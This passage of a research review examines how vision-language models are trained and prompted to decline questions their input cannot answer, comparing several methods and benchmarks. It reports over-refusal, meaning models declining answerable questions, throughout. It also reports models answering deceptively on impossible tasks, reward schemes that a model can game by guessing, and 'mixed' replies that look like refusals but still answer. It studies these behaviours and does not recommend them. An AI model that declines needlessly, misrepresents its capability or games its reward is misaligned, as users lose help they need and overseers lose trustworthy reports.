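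- $L_{\text{RC}}$ makes the rest of the text depend on the decision. The trainer swaps the letter and measures $g$, the average rise in loss per token on the correct reasoning and reply. The penalty is $\max(0,\ 0.1 - g)$. If "The listing gives no temperature" is equally likely after A and after U, $g$ is 0 and the penalty is 0.1.

The trained model takes a weighted average of two estimates of the probability that a question is answerable, one from the classifier and one from the scores of the letters A and U. The classifier's estimate has a weight of 50% in the 3-billion-parameter model and 15% in the 7-billion-parameter model. If the average is at least 50%, the model continues from A. Otherwise, it continues from U.

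He and Chen froze the original weights and trained adapters on 1,226 examples from VAD-R, 1,703 unanswerable photo questions from VizWiz and 1,703 answerable questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Each example came with a written explanation.

On the VAD-R test questions, action accuracy, the share of questions on which the model correctly chose whether to answer or decline, rose after training from 56.67% to 86.33% for the 3B model and from 59.33% to 88.67% for the 7B model. The 3B model's abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions it declined, rose from 13.3% to 86%. Before training, it tried to answer all 150 answerable questions. Afterwards it declined 20 of them, an over-refusal rate of 13.3%. The 7B model's results by question type imply an over-refusal rate of 12%.

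The loss of accuracy seems much smaller on ordinary questions. Accuracy on POPE and two other standard tests changed by less than 0.7 points, although He and Chen used only the letter scores on these tests, without the classifier. VAD-R, which has had its verbal cues filtered out, is harder.

Prompting can also reach this level. In He and Chen's comparison of prompts, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.4 mini did about as well without this training when asked to judge whether the image was enough to answer the question. A team that already uses such a model might gain as much by asking it to make that judgment first.

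### What the extra losses and explanations add

He and Chen removed parts of the method from the 3B model to see what each contributed:

| Losses used besides $L_{\text{LM}}$ and $L_{\text{route}}$ | Action accuracy | Reply follows the decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 95.7% |
| $L_{\text{margin}}$ | 78.3% | 89.0% |
| $L_{\text{RC}}$ | 78.0% | 99.7% |
| Both | 86.3% | 99.3% |

With the margin loss alone, the model more often wrote U and then answered, or wrote A and then declined. The two losses together added 13.3 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. This fits the idea that a clearer decision between U and A helps most when the reply matches it.

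They also compared the full method with plain supervised fine-tuning on different styles of target reply. "Short" targets include refusals such as "I cannot answer", and "detailed" ones explain what evidence is missing:

| Target replies | Answerable: answered | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|
| Short, without reasoning | 98.0% | 28.0% |
| Short, with reasoning | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Detailed, without reasoning | 92.0% | 63.3% |
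| Detailed, with reasoning | 88.0% | 65.3% |
| Rep2Act | 86.7% | 86.0% |

Without reasoning, detailed target replies more than doubled abstention compared with short ones, but lowered scores on answerable questions by six points. This supports having every target reply state what information is missing, as in the pairs for the striped shirt.

Forcing the model to begin with a refusal doesn't make it give the right reason. He and Chen also tested Zhao and colleagues' first-token probe. They started the reply to each question the probe flagged with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because". The 3B model made the right decision 81.3% of the time, but only 26.0% of its replies had the right answer or the right explanation, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model. For the question about the distant blue billboard, its reply wrongly stated that there was no billboard.

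### Does the training carry over to other tests?

On TUBench, Rep2Act's 3B model reached an average F1 of 53.3%, up from 29.6% for its base model. He and Chen point out that this is higher than the scores of GPT-4 Turbo (37.1%) and GPT-4o (52.2%). Rep2Act's score is still below the 65.4% that a model would get by calling every question unanswerable.

The improvement is also uneven. F1 rose from 19.0% to 62.2% on tables, where a blank patch marks the missing number, but fell from 69.1% to 68.6% on everyday photos. On photos, the untrained model already used the "unanswerable" option in TUBench's own prompts fairly well. With He and Chen's prompts, action accuracy over the whole test rose from 53.3% before training to 56.8% after it, and guessing would get about half right. Most of the large gain on VAD-R therefore seems to depend on questions that resemble the training data. A shop would need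 training examples from its own listings, and a test on listings from other sellers or product types.

### Rewarding an admission of failure

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-5 thinking this way on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible. Some coding tasks needed network access that the model didn't have, and some searches relied on tools that OpenAI had disabled. OpenAI also removed important content from users' requests, such as the image that a question was about. It rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. Deleting "cotton" from every part of a listing would create a similar case.

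GPT-5 thinking did better than o3 on the missing charts, and it also responded deceptively less often in the coding tests (17% vs. 47%) and the tests with broken browsing tools (11% vs. 61%). The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a test with underspecified and unanswerable questions, where abstention recall rose from 44% to 53%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these rewards.

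None of these scores measures over-refusal. SimpleQA gives some indication for factual questions without images, because every question in it has an answer. GPT-5 thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly, so it declined about 5%. The older o3 answered 54% correctly and 46% incorrectly, so it declined almost none. GPT-5 thinking therefore abstained slightly more often without giving fewer correct answers overall.

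### Separate rewards for right, wrong and withheld answers

Several 2026 methods for text-only models set a separate reward for abstaining. A simple scheme gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) notes that under this scheme, answering breaks even with abstaining at a 50% chance of being right, whatever the question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) makes the reward $r$ for "I don't know" adjustable, which moves the break-even point to $(1+r)/2$. At $r = 0.5$, for example, the model should answer only if it has at least a 75% chance of being right.

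Fixed rewards can fail early in training. A common procedure samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a weak model gives three wrong answers and one abstention. The average is −0.75 and the abstention scores above it, so training reinforces the abstention. The group contains no right answer to reinforce. According to *KARL* (2026), such groups initially dominate what the model learns about abstaining, and can make it abstain constantly before it has found the right answers.

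Other methods therefore vary the reward with the difficulty of the question. In *TIAR*, abstaining earns a reward of 1 if all the model's attempts at a question fail and 0 if half succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, estimates the chance of a correct answer beforehand and adjusts the reward during training if the model abstains too often or too rarely.

These rewards depend only on whether an answer is right, so a model can still gain by guessing "cotton" for every kurta. *Abstain-R1* (2026) avoids this by labelling some questions as unanswerable. On those, an answer scores 0, a refusal scores 0.3, and a refusal scores 1 if a second model confirms that it correctly identifies the missing information. On the washing question, "I can't answer" would score 0.3, and "The listing gives no washing temperature" would score 1.

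### Rewarding the steps as well as the reply

*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to vision-language models for images where a wrong guess could be dangerous. For example, a photo of unlabelled capsules that could be vitamins or illegal drugs might come with a question about how to store them. The model describes the image, judges whether the description is enough to reach a conclusion, and then replies.

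A small reward model scores each step separately. Reddy and colleagues trained it on 3,000 worked examples, half of which contained a deliberate mistake either in the description or in the judgement that followed. For the striped shirt, "No care label is visible" would pass as a description, but "so it needs a 30 °C wash" would fail as a judgement. They compared this with a reward model that scored only the final reply:

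| Model | Reward | Ambiguous images: declined | Clear, safe images: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | No training | 21.8% | 0.3% |
| | Final reply only | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| | Each step | 91.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | No training | 12.1% | 0.2% |
| | Final reply only | 28.5% | 1.3% |
| | Each step | 38.8% | 1.8% |

Compared with scoring only the reply, scoring the steps made Qwen abstain more often on ambiguous images and cut its over-refusal by more than half. Gemma also abstained more often on these images, and its over-refusal rose but stayed below 2%.

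The size of the gain depends heavily on how the judge sorts the replies. For this table, the judge could also label a reply as declining for some other reason, but the published rates add up to 100% without such replies, so they apparently exclude them. Under another scheme, which counted confident refusals as errors, Qwen's rate of correct abstention rose from 48.7% to 61.6%, a gain of 13 points instead of 69. The judge, GPT-5.4, had also helped select the ambiguous images, and no human checked the labels for the replies or the images.

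The 4.8% can't be compared directly with Rep2Act's over-refusal rate of 13.3%, because Reddy and colleagues measured over-refusal on images that were clearly safe, whereas VAD-R's answerable questions closely resemble its unanswerable ones. A fair comparison would train the same model with both methods and test it on the same answerable questions.

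## Does more refusing mean that the model recognises missing evidence?

A model may decline more often because it detects missing evidence more reliably, or because it has become more likely to decline any question, answerable or not. Either change raises abstention recall. To distinguish between them, Suresh and colleagues changed the instructions, the training and the hidden states while keeping the images and questions the same.

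InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B were tested on 900 unanswerable MoHoBench questions about 176 images that had not been used for training. A judge model, Qwen3.5, labelled each reply as an attempted answer or as an evidence-based, safety or generic refusal. It separately flagged mixed replies, which contain both refusal language and a real attempt to answer.

### Three instructions in two positions

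One instruction told the model to refuse if the image did not have enough evidence. A general one told it to refuse if the request "should not be answered", without saying why that might be. A safety instruction told it to refuse dangerous requests and answer safe ones normally. Each came either before or after the question. These are the shares of questions refused:

| Instruction | Position | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
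|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Evidence | Before | 40.9% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Evidence | After | 33.3% | 57.3% | 79.9% |
| General | Before | 55.3% | 57.4% | 56.2% |
| General | After | 47.0% | 45.0% | 62.0% |
| Safety | Before | 27.1% | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| Safety | After | 24.2% | 26.8% | 32.3% |

The general instruction and the one about evidence both raised the refusal rate by 18 to 45 points. When the instruction came before the question, InternVL3-2B gave more evidence-based refusals with the general instruction (37.3%) than with the one about evidence (31.7%). Permission to refuse seems to have mattered more for this model than being told what to check. The two larger models gave more evidence-based refusals when the instruction mentioned evidence.

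The safety instruction hardly changed how often Qwen refused overall, but it had opposite effects on two types of question. When the instruction came after the question, refusals fell from 57.2% to 41.0% on questions whose answer lies outside the image, and rose from 71.3% to 78.7% on questions with false premises. A shop that adds a routine safety instruction to its assistant could therefore get more invented answers about details the image doesn't show, such as a garment's washing temperature.

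Moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed whether the model answered or refused on 14% to 24% of the questions. For the evidence instruction, the move lowered refusal by about 8 points in both InternVL models and raised it by 15 points in Qwen. The move did not change the evidence, so a model that refused only when it recognised that evidence was missing should have changed its decisions much less often.

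However, some of these flips would happen with any disturbance. As a control for a later experiment, Suresh and colleagues added a random direction to the hidden states. The published figures imply that, with the evidence instruction in place, this changed 9% to 14% of outcomes, compared with 14% to 24% for moving that instruction. Many questions seem to lie so close to the model's boundary between answering and refusing that any small disturbance can change the outcome.

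### Refusing and answering in the same reply

Training had a larger effect. The next table gives the share of questions refused with no added instruction, followed by the share of mixed replies:

| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% / 1.8% | 26.6% / 1.6% | 34.7% / 2.4% |
| Supervised | 87.7% / 27.9% | 90.3% / 17.1% | 94.9% / 17.7% |
| ORPO | 83.9% / 33.2% | 87.3% / 13.4% | 94.2% / 22.3% |
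| DPO | 40.4% / 2.1% | 31.1% / 1.0% | 88.7% / 24.1% |
| SimPO | 20.0% / 2.8% | 27.7% / 1.7% | 38.9% / 2.6% |

Every combination that raised the refusal rate above 80% also produced many mixed replies. Mixed replies, such as the earlier "I can't tell from the listing, but 30 °C should be fine", should count as attempted answers, but the judge often labelled them as refusals. After supervised training and with the evidence instruction before the question, InternVL3-2B had a refusal rate of 99.7%. The judge labelled only three of the model's 900 replies as attempted answers but flagged 277 as mixed, so only about 69% were clean refusals.

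Suresh and colleagues repeated their comparisons without the mixed replies, and the main increases remained, so training does produce more clean refusals. But excluding mixed replies gives the model a higher score than counting them as failures would, and a customer who reads "30 °C should be fine" in a mixed reply will probably wash the shirt at 30 °C.

An evidence-based refusal can also be uninformative. After supervised training, and with no added instruction, all 854 of Qwen's refusals counted as evidence-based. Yet when Zhu and colleagues trained the same model in a similar way, their judge scored its stated reasons about as low as no explanation. These results are compatible because a refusal can count as evidence-based by citing insufficient evidence, without identifying what is missing. If every question in a test is unanswerable, a stock phrase such as "The image does not provide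 enough information" can count as evidence-based every time.

### Pushing the hidden states

The third experiment left the weights and the prompt alone. From 5,000 training questions, Suresh and colleagues took the average hidden state on questions the model refused and subtracted the average on questions it answered, after balancing the types of question. They added the resulting direction $v$ to the hidden state $h$ at one layer, while the model read the end of the prompt and wrote each token:

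$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The strength $\alpha$ was 6 or 8, depending on the model. Across three models and seven prompts, refusal rose by 1 to 15 points, and the increase was statistically clear in 20 of the 21 combinations.

They compared this with a random direction and with one computed after shuffling the "answered" and "refused" labels. Neither raised refusal, and refusal was 5 to 12 points higher with the real direction than with either of them. So not every push of that size makes these models refuse more. However, the comparison used only one random and one shuffled direction per model, and only two of the seven prompts.

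The controls don't show that the direction represents missing evidence. Both groups of questions used to build it were unanswerable, so it separates unanswerable questions that the model already declines from those that it answers anyway. It could reflect how obvious the missing evidence is, or a general readiness to decline. Comparing it with a direction built from refusals of harmful requests would help to distinguish these explanations.

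This direction also seems to be only a small part of what determines a reply. In InternVL3-2B, the push was 6 units, more than twice the 2.8 units between the two averages. If a question's position along this direction alone determined the reply, nearly every reply should have become a refusal, but with no added instruction, refusal rose by only 8 points.

### Declining questions that have answers

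Neither the trained models nor the steered ones ever refused to describe an image, in 704 requests each. This rules out blanket refusal, but the models may still refuse harder questions that the image does answer. A better test would pair questions such as "How many buttons are on the front?" and "How many buttons are on the cuff?" for a photo that shows the front clearly and hides the cuffs. The study has no such pairs, a gap noted in its limitations section. Accuracy on MMMU, the exam-style test, changed by no more than about two points, but for Qwen after supervised training the 95% interval includes a loss of nearly five points.

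MM-AQA, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, shows how large the cost can be. Besides changing the prompt, Madhusudhan and colleagues added a verifier, a second step in which the same model could approve the draft answer or replace it with "I don't know". For the picture questions, their published rates are enough to work out how many answerable questions each system declined:

| System | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: declined | Answerable: correct |
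|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 0% | 60.7% |
| With a warning about mistakes | 41.7% | 5% | 59.7% |
| With a verifier | 82.9% | 50% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 1% | 68.3% |
| With a warning about mistakes | 37.2% | 11% | 61.8% |
| With a verifier | 61.7% | 22% | 53.6% |

With the verifier, Claude declined twice as many unanswerable questions as it did with the warning, but it also declined half the questions that had answers. The gap between the first two columns is a simple measure of how well a model tells the two kinds of question apart, because a model that declines at random has a gap of zero. Claude's gap was 37 points with the warning and 33 with the verifier, so the verifier made it more cautious but no better at telling them apart. GPT-5's gap grew from 26 to 40 points, so the verifier did help there, though accuracy fell by eight points. Alternating the two steps for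 up to three rounds brought no consistent further gain.

### Other kinds of missing evidence

A model that recognised missing evidence in general should decline every kind of unanswerable question. In the Suresh study, when the evidence instruction came before the question, InternVL3-8B declined 89% of questions with a false premise and 84% of those whose answer lay outside the image, but only 42% of those with a vague reference. The training and steering methods described earlier also had uneven results. Rep2Act improved greatly on tables but not at all on everyday photos in TUBench, and Dr. No did worst when the right option was missing.

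The widest comparison, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), tested 20 language models on text only, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The same models could abstain almost perfectly on questions that nobody can answer yet and almost never on medical questions with missing details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performed almost the same.

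Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised and preference training made the model abstain more often on most kinds of question, but less often when the supplied context lacked a necessary detail. The sharpest drop came during supervised training. They suggest that the training data may contain too few questions with missing context. The washing question is of this kind, so a shop can't assume that a model trained to correct false premises will also say when a listing gives no temperature.

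### Does more reasoning help?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to do this reduced abstention on text questions, although the extra step might give a model a chance to detect missing information. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention was 24% lower on average after the reasoning training. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. In one comparison, raising a reasoning model's limit from 512 to 4,096 reasoning tokens increased accuracy, while abstention stayed flat on one set of problems and fell on another.

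The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in text-only reasoning models, which show internal signs that a problem can't be solved but don't include this in their answers. Training that rewards only correct final answers may cause this.

Those models are old now, but a 2026 comparison suggests the same. The news site The Decoder reports results from BullshitBench, a set of 100 text questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in code will affect customer retention. GPT-5.5 pushed back on about 45% of them, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation to reason, on about 35%. With only 100 questions, chance could account for some of that difference.

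There is less evidence on images, and some of it concerns hallucination rather than abstention. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on, and all eight hallucinated more on five tests of perception. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) also found that reasoning models hallucinated more and paid less attention to the image. As the earlier evidence on attention showed, finding both together does not establish that the lower attention causes the errors.

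*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this most directly, by covering the critical details of images with mosaics so that the questions could no longer be answered. The reasoning models produced more remarks such as "Let me double-check the image", but they still seldom abstained. On intact images, such remarks became steadily rarer as the reasoning went on, while remarks doubting the logic peaked midway. A model that rechecks the image mainly early in its reasoning has fewer chances to notice that a later step depends on something it can't see.

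Jin and colleagues also show an example in which OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on the mosaic covering an image, found no usable detail and rightly declined to answer. This is only one example, and o3 did far worse than GPT-5 thinking in OpenAI's test with missing charts. Both models reason before answering, so reasoning alone can't explain that difference. OpenAI's rewards for admitting failure are a more likely explanation.

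Abstention also seems to depend on what the model reasons about. On MM-AQA's picture questions, ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's abstention rate on unanswerable questions only from 1.2% to 1.6%. When Madhusudhan and colleagues had it reason about whether the evidence was available before committing to an answer, the rate was 62.8%, and accuracy on answerable questions was slightly higher than with the ordinary prompt (64.3% against 60.7%). On long documents, the abstention rate with the same method was 82.8%, but accuracy fell from 67.3% to 46.4%. The prompt also mentioned abstaining as an option, so the gain isn't due to reasoning alone. Still, a shop that uses a reasoning model would do better to ask it "Does the listing state this?" than to ask it to think more about the answer.

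### What a useful refusal contains

Suppose a customer reading a shop listing asks what the striped shirt is made of and how to wash it. "I can't answer that" is safe but withholds information the listing includes. A better reply would be "The shirt is cotton. The listing doesn't include a washing temperature. You could check the care label or ask the seller for a photo of it." This reply answers the part of the question it can, identifies what is missing and explains how to find it.

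Current scoring handles partial answers inconsistently. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as abstention if it covers only certain aspects of the question. The scheme in the Suresh study could flag the same reply as mixed, together with "I can't tell, but 30 °C should be fine", even though the listing supports "cotton" and not "30 °C". A fair score would therefore check each claim in a refusal against the source, as claim-by-claim methods do for descriptions.

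The next step depends on why the information is missing. If the care label is outside the frame, the customer needs to take another photo. If the label is blurred, the model can suggest holding the camera still or moving it back. If the question is incomplete, the model should ask for the missing detail. In one *AbstentionBench* example, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog at a dose of 5 mg per kilogram, but does not give the dog's weight. The model can explain that the dose is 5 mg times the weight in kilograms, and ask what the dog weighs.

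These details matter most to people who cannot check the photo themselves, like the blind photographers whose questions make up VizWiz. A sighted shopper who is told that a blue shirt is red will see the mistake, but a blind shopper may find out only after someone else sees the shirt, if at all. A wrong answer can therefore do more harm to a blind shopper. A needless refusal can too, because the shopper may have no other quick way to learn the colour.

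The studies compared here don't measure how people weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of a refusal. Their scores come from answer keys and judge models, which can be used to count refusals but not to measure whether a refusal helped. A direct test would give blind and low-vision shoppers wrong answers, refusals with no explanation and refusals that state what information is missing, then record what they bought, what they checked and when they stopped trusting the assistant. A shop could use the results to set the penalty for a wrong answer instead of guessing.
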